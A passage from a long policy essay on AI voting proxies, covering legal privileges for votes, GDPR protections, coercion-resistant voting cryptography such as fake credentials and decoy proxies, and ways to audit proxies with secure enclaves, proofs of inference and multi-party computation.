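These decisions would do little for the tenant, because they protect preparation for a lawsuit and she was preparing to vote. If she claimed a general right to privacy, her opponent could cite the January ruling in the OpenAI case, which Rakoff quotes. It held that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to a platform that keeps them in the normal course of business. Running the proxy at home would answer that argument, but it wouldn't stop a search warrant, as Heppner found. Loeb & Loeb note that the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves, doesn't cover the contents of documents they created voluntarily.

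### The privilege not to reveal a vote

American law has a separate privilege for votes. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 507, quoted in Presnell on Privileges' *Don't Want to Reveal Your Clinton or Trump Vote?* (2016), would have let anyone refuse to disclose "the tenor of his vote" (how he voted) at a political election by secret ballot. Congress rejected this and the other proposed privileges and left the matter to the courts. Only a few federal courts have recognised a vote privilege since, according to Presnell on Privileges' *The Political-Vote Privilege* (2014), which cites the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *D'Aurizio v. Borough of Palisades Park* (1995) as an example. Most states recognise one. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Rule 507 Political vote* (2023) closely follows the federal draft and makes an exception for votes cast illegally.

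A tenant in Hawaii could rely on this rule if a lawyer asked her in court how she had voted on a rent cap, and probably also if he asked how her proxy had voted for her. But if he subpoenaed her provider instead, she would have no question to refuse to answer. A judge might let her assert the privilege over the provider's log, much as clients can assert theirs over papers their lawyers hold, though that would stretch a rule about a person's refusal to speak. The rule's wording fits the preference record even less well. "I want much stricter rent control" is an opinion, and a proxy's answer to a test question about next month's measure is only a forecast. A vote on what an AI may do next week might not count as a political election.

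An owner could even lose the privilege by using a hosted proxy. Under Section 1050 of the California Evidence Code, a voter loses it if she "previously made an unprivileged disclosure of the tenor of [her] vote". A tenant who reads her log and tells the proxy that it was right to vote yes may have made such a disclosure. A Californian court would have to choose between Rakoff's reasoning, on which she has told a third party, and the reasoning in *Morgan*, on which she could still expect some privacy.

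Massachusetts offers better protection. Under *Section 516 Political Voter Disqualification* (2024) in the Massachusetts Guide to Evidence, nobody may ask voters in a legal proceeding how they voted, and the voters may not disclose it, unless the court finds fraud or intentional wrongdoing. The rule comes from a 1982 decision that a voter acting in good faith cannot waive the right to a secret ballot, so no one can pressure her into waiving it. But the rule covers only what voters disclose in legal proceedings, so it doesn't stop a landlord from asking a voter at home.

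### Political opinions under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much more of the proxy. Article 9 bans processing personal data that reveal political opinions, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. So a tenant's complaint about her boiler would probably count as sensitive once a proxy used it to decide how she votes on rents.

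Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate residents' party leanings from social and demographic data, and a man it had linked to a party sued under the GDPR. An Austrian court ordered it to stop processing his data in this way. But in 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. He had to show that the breach had harmed him, though the harm didn't have to be serious. So an owner whose provider secretly sorted her by expected vote could win an order to stop it but receive no compensation unless she showed that it had harmed her.

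Article 9 allows processing that is necessary for legal claims, so it doesn't work as a privilege in court. A state that hosted proxies would probably need a special statute, because consent given to a public authority is, according to the GDPR's preamble, unlikely to be free. The regulation also excludes purely personal and household activities, so it wouldn't cover a record the tenant keeps for herself on her own phone, or a husband who reads it there.

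### When a right of access becomes a threat

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, normally free and within a month. An owner might need this copy to find out what her proxy has got wrong. Her landlord would also find it useful, because it comes from the provider, covers the whole log, and would be hard for her to doctor if he made her forward the provider's email while he watched.

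In the earlier calculation, she had a 35% chance of getting away with disobeying, and the smallest bribe that worked was about $67. If the official copy cut that chance to 10%, the smallest bribe would fall to 40 / (0.95 − 0.10), or about $47. A provider couldn't simply refuse to give her the copy, so a right meant to protect her would weaken receipt-freeness.

British employers used to exploit the same right by making job applicants request their own police records and hand them over. Section 184 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for an employer to demand such records from staff or applicants, or for a business to make them a condition of serving a customer. Even asking is an offence if the person asking knows that the other person would reasonably feel obliged to agree, or is reckless about whether they would. A landlord who politely asks a tenant for the file in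 the month their lease is up for renewal fits that description well.

He would still be safe from prosecution. Section 184 covers only health records, records of convictions and cautions, and certain records connected with public bodies' statutory functions, and only if the person they concern obtains them through an access request. Preference records aren't covered, and a landlord who reads the log over his tenant's shoulder doesn't need her to make an access request. Parliament could add preference records and voting logs to the list and extend the offence to every way of seeing them. That would probably deter large employers, who leave a trail of emails and forms. It would do little to stop a husband from demanding to see his wife's log, since the section applies to employers and businesses, and few wives would report their husbands anyway.

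Legislators could also narrow the right of access, which Article 23 of the GDPR allows for certain purposes, including protecting the rights of others. For example, an owner could go to a public office and read her proxy's log in a private booth, without taking a copy away. She could then correct the proxy and, with no copy to show, tell her landlord whatever she liked about it. The drawback is that most people would make the trip once a year at most.

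### A ballot, personal data or neither

In most American states, existing law would probably treat the votes in a proxy's log differently from the preference record behind them. The votes could arguably count as ballots, at least when someone asks the owner about them in court. The preference record would be a company's business record, and a litigant could demand it like any other. In Europe, both would be sensitive personal data, and the provider could not lawfully use them for its own political purposes without the owner's explicit consent or another exception.

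Even the stronger European data protection law mostly works by giving people control over their data, including the power to agree to its disclosure, a power that a secret ballot deliberately withholds from voters. A preference record therefore needs its own rules, because it is neither a ballot nor ordinary personal data.

Massachusetts's rule is the best starting point. A legislature could extend it to the preference record, the log and any test answers, no matter who stores them. It could also bar courts from ordering the disclosure of a named owner's file, even if the owner agrees. The law would need an exception for prosecuting vote buyers, since the altered records may be the only proof. A judge could let an investigator search for the sentence a buyer dictated and see when each owner added it, while keeping the rest of the file closed.

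## Delegated votes that cannot be proved to a coercer

No rule of evidence can stop a landlord from watching his tenant vote. Cryptographers have instead given the tenant a way to show him a vote that seems genuine but is never counted.

### Genuine and fake credentials

Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, who drew up the list of coercers' tactics mentioned earlier, published the best-known design in 2005. A system called Civitas later extended it and turned it into working software. Kulyk, Neumann and colleagues (2017), in *Coercion-resistant Proxy Voting*, describe how an election runs under it:

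1. Several registration officers each give the voter a secret random number in private and publish an encrypted copy beside her name on a public online noticeboard. Her credential is the product of these numbers, so no single officer knows it.
2. To vote, her device encrypts her choice and her credential and sends the pair through an anonymous channel, which hides where it came from.
3. When voting ends, the counting officials throw out malformed and duplicate ballots. They shuffle the rest, and also the list of published credentials, and re-encrypt every entry so that nobody can follow it through the shuffle.
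4. The officials check whether the credential on each ballot matches one on the list. They drop ballots that match nothing and decrypt the votes on the others.

The check in the last step must not reveal the credentials. If c and c′ are two encrypted credentials, the officials jointly decrypt (c/c′)ʳ, where r is a random number that none of them knows alone. The result is 1 if the credentials are equal and a meaningless number if they aren't.

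Suppose the landlord demands the tenant's credential so that he can vote in her place. She makes up a random number and gives him that. He uses it to vote no on the rent cap, but the officials drop his ballot after shuffling it with the others. He may learn how many ballots they dropped, but not whether his was one of them. When he has gone, she votes yes with her real credential.

He might ask her to prove that the number is genuine. The registration officers give her a proof that it is, but she could have forged that proof herself, so it convinces nobody else. He sees the same things whether or not she obeys, so in the earlier bribery calculation p₁ equals p₀ and no payment is large enough.

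Kulyk and colleagues list eight assumptions behind this result. The two most important to a tenant are that the coercer is absent when she registers and that her voting device is uncompromised, since spyware on her phone could reveal the genuine credential to him. At least one registration officer must also be honest and reach her over a channel that nobody can tap, and enough of the counting officials must keep their shares of the decryption key to themselves.

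She also needs a moment alone to vote, at any time before the deadline. That is an advantage over Estonia's online system, which lets voters replace a coerced vote with a later one. Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025) point out in *TRIP* that a coercer can defeat the Estonian method by standing over the voter at the last minute or by keeping her identity card until voting closes.

### Registering in a booth

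TRIP is the registration half of a voting system called Votegral, and it has voters do the step that must be private in a government office. A voter goes there once every few elections and prints her credentials on paper at a kiosk inside a privacy booth. For the real credential, the kiosk prints a code, she picks an envelope from a pile and scans the random number on it, and the kiosk then prints two more codes. For a fake one, she scans the envelope first and the kiosk then prints all three codes at once. She puts each receipt in its envelope and marks the envelopes in a way only she understands. She can make as many fakes as she has time for.

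The order of printing matters because the codes form a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is genuine, meaning a proof that reveals nothing else. If the kiosk has to print the first code before it reads the number on the envelope, it can complete the proof only if the credential is genuine. If it reads the number first, it can work backwards and produce a proof that looks valid for a fake credential. The finished papers look alike, so only the voter's memory of the order distinguishes them, and she can't prove that order to anyone else.

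Most voters can therefore check the kiosk without trusting it, but voters under coercion must trust it because a dishonest registrar could tell the coercer which paper is genuine. Officials also have to keep phones out of the booth, since a video of the printing would prove to a coercer which paper is genuine.

In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) tested the procedure on 150 people in a suburban park in Boston. They let 120 of them make fake credentials, and 96% of this group understood what the fakes were for. Just over half said they would make fake credentials in a real election. About a quarter of the people in the study had experienced coercion or knew someone who had. Family was the most common source, including spouses who watched the voting and dictated the choice.

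Participants had more trouble using the credentials. Of the 92 people who made at least one fake, nine failed to vote with their genuine credential, even though they had marked the envelopes themselves less than half an hour earlier. The study didn't measure how many people would mix up their credentials after a year. In a real election nobody could warn these voters, because a message that a vote hadn't counted would be just as useful to the coercer.

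The researchers also rigged the kiosk for some participants so that it kept the genuine credential and issued only fakes. Only 10% reported this, or 47% if the instructional video had shown them what a hacked kiosk does. Even 10% may be enough to catch large-scale fraud. At that rate, a kiosk that keeps the genuine credentials of 50 voters has about a 0.5% chance of going unreported. But this assumes officials believe the voters who complain, and it does little to protect a single voter whose credential someone wants to steal.

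### Delegating to another person

Kulyk and colleagues extended the 2005 design to elections in which a voter can delegate her vote to someone she trusts. They call this person a proxy, meaning a human delegate rather than software. A coercer can still pressure the voter directly, but he can also order her to delegate to someone he controls, or threaten a delegate who holds many people's votes into handing them over or casting them as he says.

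The registration officers give each voter T credentials, ranked from 1 to T, and the count includes only her highest-ranked valid vote. With T = 3, a tenant could give her second credential to an economist she admires and her third to her sister. If the economist doesn't vote, the sister's vote counts. If the tenant decides to cast her own vote, she uses the first credential, which cancels both delegations. She can fake any of the three, so if a coercer orders her to delegate to him, she can give him a random number instead of a real credential.

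Protecting the delegate is harder, because a coercer can test her by anonymously delegating a credential to her and checking whether it is among those she hands over. Kulyk and colleagues therefore put a delegation server between voters and delegates. The voter disguises her credential by raising it to a secret power x, and the server re-encrypts it and passes it to the delegate. The voter sends x to the delegate separately, and the delegate uses it to remove the disguise and cast the vote without seeing the credential. The coercer can no longer recognise the credential he planted, so the delegate can satisfy him with fakes. She also can't tell which of the credentials she holds are valid, so she can't prove to a buyer how many votes she controls.

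All this depends on the server's operator and more than two-thirds of the counting officials keeping their secrets. The ranking also leaks information, because the officials have to group each voter's ballots to find the highest-ranked one. An attacker who posts 1,000 ballots on behalf of one tenant could later recognise her group by its size. If he demanded all three of her credentials and voted with one chosen at random, he can then check whether a valid vote appears at the rank he used. If she gave him fakes and voted with a genuine credential, she avoids detection only if she happened to pick the same rank, which has a probability of 1/T.

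That would be a poor defence. With T = 3, and a voter who always passes the check if she obeys, the smallest bribe that works on a $40 vote is 40/(1 − 1/3), or $60. That is less than the $67 the buyer needed for a readable proxy that its owner could sometimes doctor. The officials can close the leak by padding every group to the size of the largest, but with 1,000 hostile ballots in a city of 100,000 voters, they would have to add about 100 million ballots. Kulyk and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

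### Kite and the missing protection

*Kite*, a 2026 Stanford paper by Nazirkhanova, Gunjur and colleagues, describes a more recent design that hides delegations from everyone except the voter but lets her prove what she did. It is meant to help members of DAOs, where delegates often decide the result. In Nouns, one such organisation, delegates cast 78% of the votes on the average proposal in August 2025. Delegations there are public, and members hesitate to withdraw one because the delegate will notice.

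Suppose a member has 10 tokens and can choose among three delegates. To choose the third, she posts encryptions of the numbers 0, 0 and 10, with a zero-knowledge proof that she owns the tokens and has filled in the list properly. Software adds her numbers to the delegates' encrypted totals without decrypting anything. Everyone can see that she has delegated, but even the third delegate doesn't find out that she chose him. Creating the proof took between 7 and 167 seconds on an ordinary laptop, depending on how many delegates she hid her choice among, with 25 in the slowest case. She needs to do this only when she changes delegates, so the wait hardly matters. Delegates can then vote publicly or in secret.

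Nazirkhanova and colleagues don't claim that Kite is receipt-free, and a vote buyer could exploit this. The member's software encrypted her list using random numbers. If she gives those numbers to the buyer, he can encrypt 0, 0 and 10 himself and compare the result with what she posted. If they match, he knows she chose the delegate he named. If that delegate votes publicly, the buyer also knows how the delegate votes with her tokens in every later election. He doesn't have to check her choice again, because Kite records withdrawals publicly and he can stop paying when he sees one.

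Adding fake credentials to Kite would be difficult. Fake credentials work by hiding which key is really the voter's, as Nazirkhanova and colleagues note, but in a DAO the voting power belongs to a publicly known account. An AI proxy that votes for a DAO member would have the same problem. In a public election with one vote per person, officials could issue credentials in a booth.

### A decoy proxy

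A tenant with a genuine and a fake voting credential could run an AI proxy on each and show her landlord only the one with the fake credential. He reads this decoy's preference record, asks how it will vote on the rent cap, and makes her add an instruction to vote no. On voting day, the decoy casts an encrypted no vote and logs it. Officials leave that vote out of the count because its credential is fake, and the other proxy votes yes with the genuine one.

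One advantage of a software proxy over voting by hand is that the voter doesn't need a private moment for each vote once she has given the genuine credential to the right proxy. Her landlord could sit in her kitchen all day while the proxy voted on a server elsewhere.

The best contents for the decoy's record depend on what she fears. If she only wants to keep control of her vote, an exact copy of the genuine record is best. He can't catch her in a lie because the record contains none, and he expects the proxy to favour the cap until he has it changed. But he also learns her real views and her past votes, and he may evict her for them.

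A voter who wants to hide her opinions from her husband has to invent false ones. This is much easier with a small record, which also seemed best for privacy. If the record is thirty policy answers, she could change the three about housing and adjust a few about taxes and planning to match. She would need to invent a different past if the record held years of emails and a two-hour life story, and her husband wouldn't believe it even if a language model wrote it for her.

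A landlord who knows about decoys will ask for the other proxy. The tenant can give him a second decoy, then a third, and he cannot tell whether he has the genuine one. This works only if nothing else connects her accounts. A monthly bill for three proxies would reveal how many she has, and so would a copy of all the data the provider holds under her name. The provider would therefore have to identify customers by their credentials alone, which would make it hard to help someone who has forgotten her password.

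The owner also has to maintain the decoy. If she never answers its questions, it will begin to look abandoned, and a husband would notice that she spends her evenings correcting a different proxy. She could also mix up the credentials. The nine people in Boston who used the wrong one each lost a single mock vote, but an owner who gave the fake credential to her real proxy could lose 4,500 votes a year while her log looked normal.

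The computing would be manageable. According to *Votegral*, a doctoral thesis on the whole system, a prototype counted a million ballots in about 14 hours on one 128-core machine. If a million owners each cast 12 votes a day, the count would need seven or eight such machines running around the clock, or about fifteen if every owner also ran a decoy.

### An override vote that leaves no trace

The tenant could instead show her landlord her only proxy, let him change it, and later replace its vote with her own. The ranked credentials of Kulyk and colleagues would let her do this by giving the proxy her second credential and keeping the first.

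Kulyk and Volkamer, in *A Proxy Voting Scheme Ensuring Participation Privacy and Receipt-Freeness*, use a different method, which they take from an earlier extension of the Helios voting system. The officials multiply together all the encrypted ballots in a voter's name. Suppose that A is the code for no and B the code for yes. If a coerced ballot contains A, the voter can later send one containing B/A, and the product is

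A × (B/A) = B

A trustee posts a random number of dummy ballots in every voter's name. Each contains the number 1, so it changes nothing, but an observer can't tell whether an extra ballot came from the trustee or the voter. To correct a coerced vote, the voter has to know what the coerced ballot contained. If the coercer cast it himself and didn't tell her, her correction could spoil the vote without turning it into the one she wants. Kulyk and Volkamer also assume that she can cast at least one ballot unobserved, and they don't try to protect her from an order to abstain.

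Leaving an override out of the proxy's log hides it from the landlord but also makes it harder for the proxy's owner to confirm that the override counted.

The larger difficulty is that the proxy casts far more votes than she can review. If she reads one measure a week and overrides the proxy on it, she replaces 52 votes a year out of 4,500, or about 1.2%. That is enough to thwart a landlord who cares about a single rent cap, but useless against a company that has bought all her votes for the year. She could have software override every vote on a list of topics, but that software would be a second proxy, and she would have to hide it from the coercer just as she would hide the genuine one behind a decoy. Some votes on directing an AI might also open and close within an hour, so a coercer could prevent an override by staying with her for that hour.

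### When the coercer has everything

Both methods require the owner to keep something from the coercer. If he holds her only phone and knows every password, he can do whatever she can. In *Votexx*, Chaum, Carback and colleagues treat this as a basic limit. A voting system can't distinguish a voter from someone who has and knows everything she does, so it can't count her vote and reject his.

Chaum and colleagues let a voter cancel a vote cast with her keys. Each voter proves at registration that she has memorised a passphrase for her secret keys, so a thief who copies the keys can't deprive her of them. She can also give them to a friend, called a hedgehog, who watches the noticeboard and cancels any vote that someone else casts with them. Nobody can stop the cancellation or find out who made it. However, the voter must speak privately with the friend beforehand, and she doesn't get her vote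 back.

A coercer still gains less from a cancelled vote than from a stolen one. In the earlier example, a company had to switch 201 proxies to defeat a pause that was winning by 5,200 votes to 4,800. If hedgehogs cancelled those 201 votes, the pause would still win by 4,999 to 4,800, and the company would need to control 401 proxies to defeat it. Software could do the hedgehog's job for thousands of votes a year, because cancelling every vote takes no judgement.

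| What the coercer has or wants | Decoy proxy | Override vote | Cancelled vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A look at her screen | Works | Works | Works, but wastes her vote |
| A permanent login | Works if it is the decoy's | Works if the log omits it | Works, but wastes her vote |
| Her only device | Works if the genuine proxy runs elsewhere | Works if she can borrow another | Works if a friend acts for her |
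| Every secret she knows | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Her abstention | Works | Works in some designs | Gives him what he wants |

None of these methods helps much if the coercer runs the election. An authoritarian government could install a respectable voting system and keep all the decryption keys. Giustolisi, Rakeei and Lenzini, in *Anamorphic Voting*, look for ways a voter could still tell an outside auditor how she really wanted to vote.

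Encrypting a ballot requires a random number. In one scheme, the voter's software computes that number from the auditor's public key and the voter's true preference. When the government decrypts the ballot, it finds the vote it ordered and sees nothing odd about the random number. The auditor finds the true preference by using a private key to test each candidate until one matches the number. The method doesn't change the official result. It works with several existing systems, including Estonia's, though voters there might need a modified app. If the government also hosted the voters' AI proxies, it could read the voters' true preferences in the proxies' records without decrypting any ballots.

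### An adviser and a voting booth

The simplest defence is to give the proxy no credential. The proxy reads the measures and recommends a vote, and its owner then goes to a booth and votes as she likes.

This restores the secrecy of an ordinary paper ballot. The landlord can read the adviser's record, test it and dictate new entries, but the voter can ignore whatever it then recommends. He learns only a forecast of her vote, like the data company's report on Mary. He can't make a bribe depend on it, though her neighbours could still shun her over it. Ballot photographs would also remain a problem. Merino and colleagues described four forms of coercion and vote buying to the Boston participants, who thought that selling a ballot photograph was the most likely.

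People could vote on far fewer questions in a booth than through a proxy. Four voting days a year with twenty measures each would come to 80 votes, less than 2% of the 4,500 that a proxy could cast. Representatives or officials would have to decide the rest. If the public were directing a very capable AI, the booth might have to be reserved for the questions that a coercer would most want to control, such as whether to pause the AI or replace the company that runs it.

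People can choose a proxy in the booth instead of voting on each measure, which keeps both the booth and the large number of votes. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022), an early draft of the Boston team's system, includes an option for voters who can't hide a genuine credential at home. They delegate their real vote to a political party in the booth and leave with only fake credentials.

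A tenant could similarly choose from a list of public AI proxies, run by parties, unions or tenants' groups, each with a published record that anyone could test. Her landlord would find nothing to inspect in her home, and the proxy would cast all 4,500 votes. But if she chose the tenants' group's proxy, it would vote as the group wanted, even where she disagreed. She would also have to trust the kiosk to record her choice, and could change it only by going back.

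## Checking a proxy without exposing its owner's votes

Hiding a proxy from a landlord also hides it from people who have good reasons to check it. A tenant may want to know whether her proxy votes as she would. An election office may want to know whether the provider ran the program it promised. Homeowners who lost a vote on a rent cap may suspect that the model behind everyone's proxies favours tenants. Only the tenant's check requires her political views. Auditors can do the other checks with proofs, invented voters and totals, so they shouldn't need anyone's named preference record.

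### Comparing the proxy with its owner

The obvious test is to give the tenant and her proxy the same measures and count the disagreements. If the proxy disagrees with her on a share d of all measures, the chance that it agrees with her on n measures picked at random is

(1 − d)ⁿ

At d = 5%, this drops below one in twenty when n reaches 59. So if the two agree 59 times in a row, she can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 5% of measures. To lower that limit to 1%, she needs 299 agreements in a row. If they disagree once, she needs 93 answers instead of 59 for the 5% limit. At 4,500 votes a year, disagreeing on 5% of measures would still mean 225 wrong votes, and 1% would mean 45.

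At ten seconds a question, 59 answers take about ten minutes and 299 take about fifty. The measures have to be a random sample of those the proxy will vote on, and the owner's answers can't already be in the record, or the test would only show that the proxy can look them up. She also has to answer before she sees the proxy's choice, because a fluent explanation might persuade her to agree.

Hardly any proxy would match its owner on 59 ordinary survey questions in a row. The people in Park and colleagues' study gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time. At that rate, a perfect copy of the tenant made two weeks earlier would match her on all 59 questions about once in 750,000 attempts. The standard makes sense only for questions on which she has a settled view. She could find these by answering each question twice and dropping those where her answer changed. Otherwise she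 can only estimate how often the proxy agrees with her. If it agrees on 73 questions out of 100, the true rate could be about nine points higher or lower, and halving that margin takes 400 questions.

Each saved test is also a new record of her political views. With fifty-nine answers, it is about as long as the policy section of Smartvote's full questionnaire, and a landlord who found it could learn her views without opening the proxy. Keeping the answers would let her rerun the test in seconds when the provider updates its model, instead of answering everything again, but it would be safer to keep only the score and the date. After an update, the provider, which already has her record, could run the old and new models on last year's measures and tell her how many votes would have changed.

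### Owners who never look

Most owners probably won't run such a test. On Habermolt, a platform where agents write opinions for their users, Low and colleagues found that only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one. Of all the opinions, 82% were never revised, even though a weekly email made revision easy by linking straight to the opinion most likely to be wrong.

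Some of the other 83 users may have read their agents' opinions and liked them. But these users had chosen to try an experimental platform, and voters who got a proxy from their city might well take less interest. The stakes were also lower, since no law depended on what the agents wrote.

The platform also couldn't tell why a user had made a correction. She might have caught a mistake or changed her mind, and Low and colleagues suggest asking her which. This matters for a proxy because only mistakes belong in the provider's error rate. An owner who typed in a sentence that her landlord had dictated would presumably say that she had changed her mind.

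The weekly email has two weaknesses that would carry over to a voting system. The software that picks the suspicious opinion compares it with the agent's stored memory, so it can catch a vote that contradicts that memory but not an error in the memory itself. The email also reports what the agent did, and a user's husband might read it in her inbox. An email that only asked her to log in would be more private, but fewer people would respond to it.

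Owners' complaints may still reveal faults in a shared model. If 9% of owners noticed and corrected errors, a fault that changed the votes of 1,000 people would produce about 90 corrections, which a provider could hardly miss. An error that affected one owner would go uncorrected about nine times out of ten. Such errors mostly affect owners with unusual views, so relying on owners to inspect their proxies would best protect typical voters, even though owners with unusual views need more protection.

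### Proof that the approved program ran

A proxy's test results are useful only if the provider keeps running the program that was tested. The provider might later switch to a cheaper model, shorten the preference records to save money, or add an instruction that favours its own projects. An auditor could detect these changes by recomputing every vote from the preference records, but would then learn how everyone voted. Secure enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation each avoid some of that exposure.

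A secure enclave is the most practical of these today. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how it works for AI models. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program, a short string that changes if the program is altered. A chip in the provider's server signs a certificate, or attestation, giving the fingerprint of the program the server is running. The owner's device sends her record only if the two fingerprints match, and encrypts it so that nothing outside the enclave can read it. Public logs keep the old certificates, so an auditor can check months later which program ran on the day of a vote.

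*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that this causes a slowdown of less than 7%. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which builds on this kind of hardware, so a proxy provider might soon be able to rent it from a leading lab.

An enclave could also run the tenant's own test. It would take in her answers and her record and release only the score. The rules would have to fix the questions and let only her supply the answers. Otherwise, an outsider could submit a one-question test with the answer "yes" and learn from the score how her proxy would vote.

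Enclaves have failed in both research and practice. *TEE.fail*, an attack published in 2025, defeated the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as cheap and simple, although the attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD offers no fix, saying that physical attacks are outside what the product covers. Schneier replies that enclaves exist to resist attackers with physical access. He is right in the case of proxies, because the company that might want to read the records also owns the building that houses the servers. An election office could keep the servers under guard in somebody else's building, but it would then have to trust the guards.

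Ordinary carelessness may be the bigger problem. In the autumn of 2026 a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited to see whether anyone used them. One of the providers that apparently leaked them, Phala, sells only enclave-based inference. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. At another provider, NEAR AI, the enclave worked as designed, but attackers got in through flaws in the software it ran. Anyone could read the code, but few experts had. Miller counts one professional audit of the software underlying these services, in 2025, and admits that he and other volunteers reviewed a third company's encryption and missed a serious flaw.

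Planted secrets would make a good test of whether proxy providers leak voters' opinions. An election office could register a few hundred invented citizens, each with a working email address and a wavering opinion on a coming measure, and see whether a campaign ever emailed them.

### Proofs of inference

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that an enclave only moves the owner's trust from the provider to the chipmaker. A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a given model produced a given answer, without requiring the owner to trust either company. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string of data that fixes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each answer, and it couldn't produce a valid proof if it had used another model.

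These proofs have become much faster to produce in a short time. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token, a word or piece of a word, from a model with 7 billion weights. A year later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single high-end graphics chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Running the model with a proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much computation as running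 it without one.

FlashProve hides the model's weights, but the sensitive parts of a proxy are the request, which includes the owner's preference record, and the reply, which is the vote. Song's design lets a verifier check a reply using the visible request, the reply and the proof, without seeing any hidden instructions. A provider might therefore treat each owner's record as a hidden instruction. The reply would still be visible, so a voting system would have to add a second proof that the encrypted ballot contains the same answer. In every version, the provider sees the record because it needs it to make the proof.

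Some technical limits that hardly matter for a chatbot would matter for a vote. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that FlashProve covers windows of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one token of the answer. One token is enough for "yes" or "no", but a ten-kilobyte ballot measure is roughly 2,500 tokens, too long for the window even without the preference record. Song's design checks random samples of the computation and, at its default settings, tolerates a reply in which just under half the tokens break the rules. That may be acceptable in a long essay, but not in a one-word answer.

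Solberg's own system proves the whole reply and can handle 16,384 tokens. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long to make as running the model. But the proof isn't zero-knowledge, so it reveals parts of the computation to whoever checks it. It also applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one test on Wikipedia text, that version and the usual one gave the same most likely next word 86.3% of the time. A proxy would have to vote with the whole-number version for the proof to cover the program that cast the vote.

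At 6.4 cents each, proving all 4,500 of an owner's votes would cost $288 a year, which is too much for most cities. A cheaper check would require the provider to post its encrypted votes before an auditor picks a random sample for it to prove. The arithmetic is the same as for the tenant's test. If 5% of the votes came from the wrong program, 59 random proofs would expose at least one 95% of the time and cost less than $4. The number of proofs doesn't grow with the number of voters.

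In the earlier example, a company had to switch 201 of 10,000 proxies to save its project from a pause. If the provider switched them by secretly running another program for those owners, checking proofs for about 150 randomly chosen proxies would detect it 95% of the time. The proofs would cost under $10 in total at Solberg's price, although zero-knowledge proofs might cost more. If the company instead paid the 201 owners to edit their records, all 150 proofs would pass, because the approved program would have run correctly on the edited records.

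### Splitting the data between servers

Multi-party computation can hide the preference record even from the provider by splitting each number into random parts. Suppose the tenant's answer on rent control is 9, and the arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 99. Her phone picks a random number, say 62, for one server and sends 47 to another. The two add up to 109, which wraps around to 9, but neither number alone reveals anything about her answer. By exchanging messages, the servers can add and multiply such hidden numbers, and so run a whole model, without revealing the inputs to either server. They only have to output the encrypted vote.

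Language models involve so many multiplications that the messages become enormous. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) estimates that such methods would make a 70-billion-weight model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower and require 18 to 58 gigabytes of traffic per token produced. *Trusted Model Environment* gives about five minutes per token for a model a tenth that size.

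Newer designs reduce the overhead by moving only part of the work to a server. *Maverick* (2026) describes a laptop that hands the heaviest calculations to a server and checks the results itself. Together they can run the 400-billion-weight Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens a second, which is fast enough for anyone's votes. That speed includes only the checking, and hiding the owner's data from the server slows it down. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that once a system can run a model on hidden data, some forms of verification add little computation.

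The last column of the table gives the extra cost for one owner. The figure for proofs uses Solberg's price, and the one for multi-party computation assumes a 70-billion-weight model that answers each measure in one token.

| Method | Who can't read the record | Who still can | Extra cost of 4,500 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The provider's staff | Anyone who defeats the chip or the software inside it | Less than 7% more computing |
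| Zero-knowledge proof | The auditor, if the design hides the request | The provider | About $288, or a few dollars for random checks |
| Multi-party computation | Any one server | The servers, if they work together | At least 81 terabytes of traffic |

All of these costs come from running a large language model on private data, and a city could avoid most of them. The model could read only the public text of each measure and score it on thirty or so issues, such as how far it tightens rent control. Each owner's phone would then compare the scores with her answers, using a formula like the one Atkinson and Saproza tested on German voters. Her record would never leave the phone. The city would have to prove the model's work once per measure instead of once per voter, so the $288 would cover everybody. Anyone could read the scores and dispute them before the vote.

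Such a proxy would be cruder. It couldn't account for an exemption for small landlords unless one of the thirty issues covered it, and one bad score would affect every voter. But it would use about as much personal data as seemed sufficient anyway, and it wouldn't need an enclave.

### Buterin's stewards and a reply

Vitalik Buterin's February 2026 proposal combines all of the tools above. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) quotes his post: "We use personal LLMs to solve the attention problem." Each member of a DAO would have a model trained on her past messages and stated values. The model would vote on thousands of routine decisions and bring her only the important ones. Enclaves or multi-party computation would keep the contents private, and zero-knowledge proofs would let her prove she was entitled to vote without revealing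 her account or choice.

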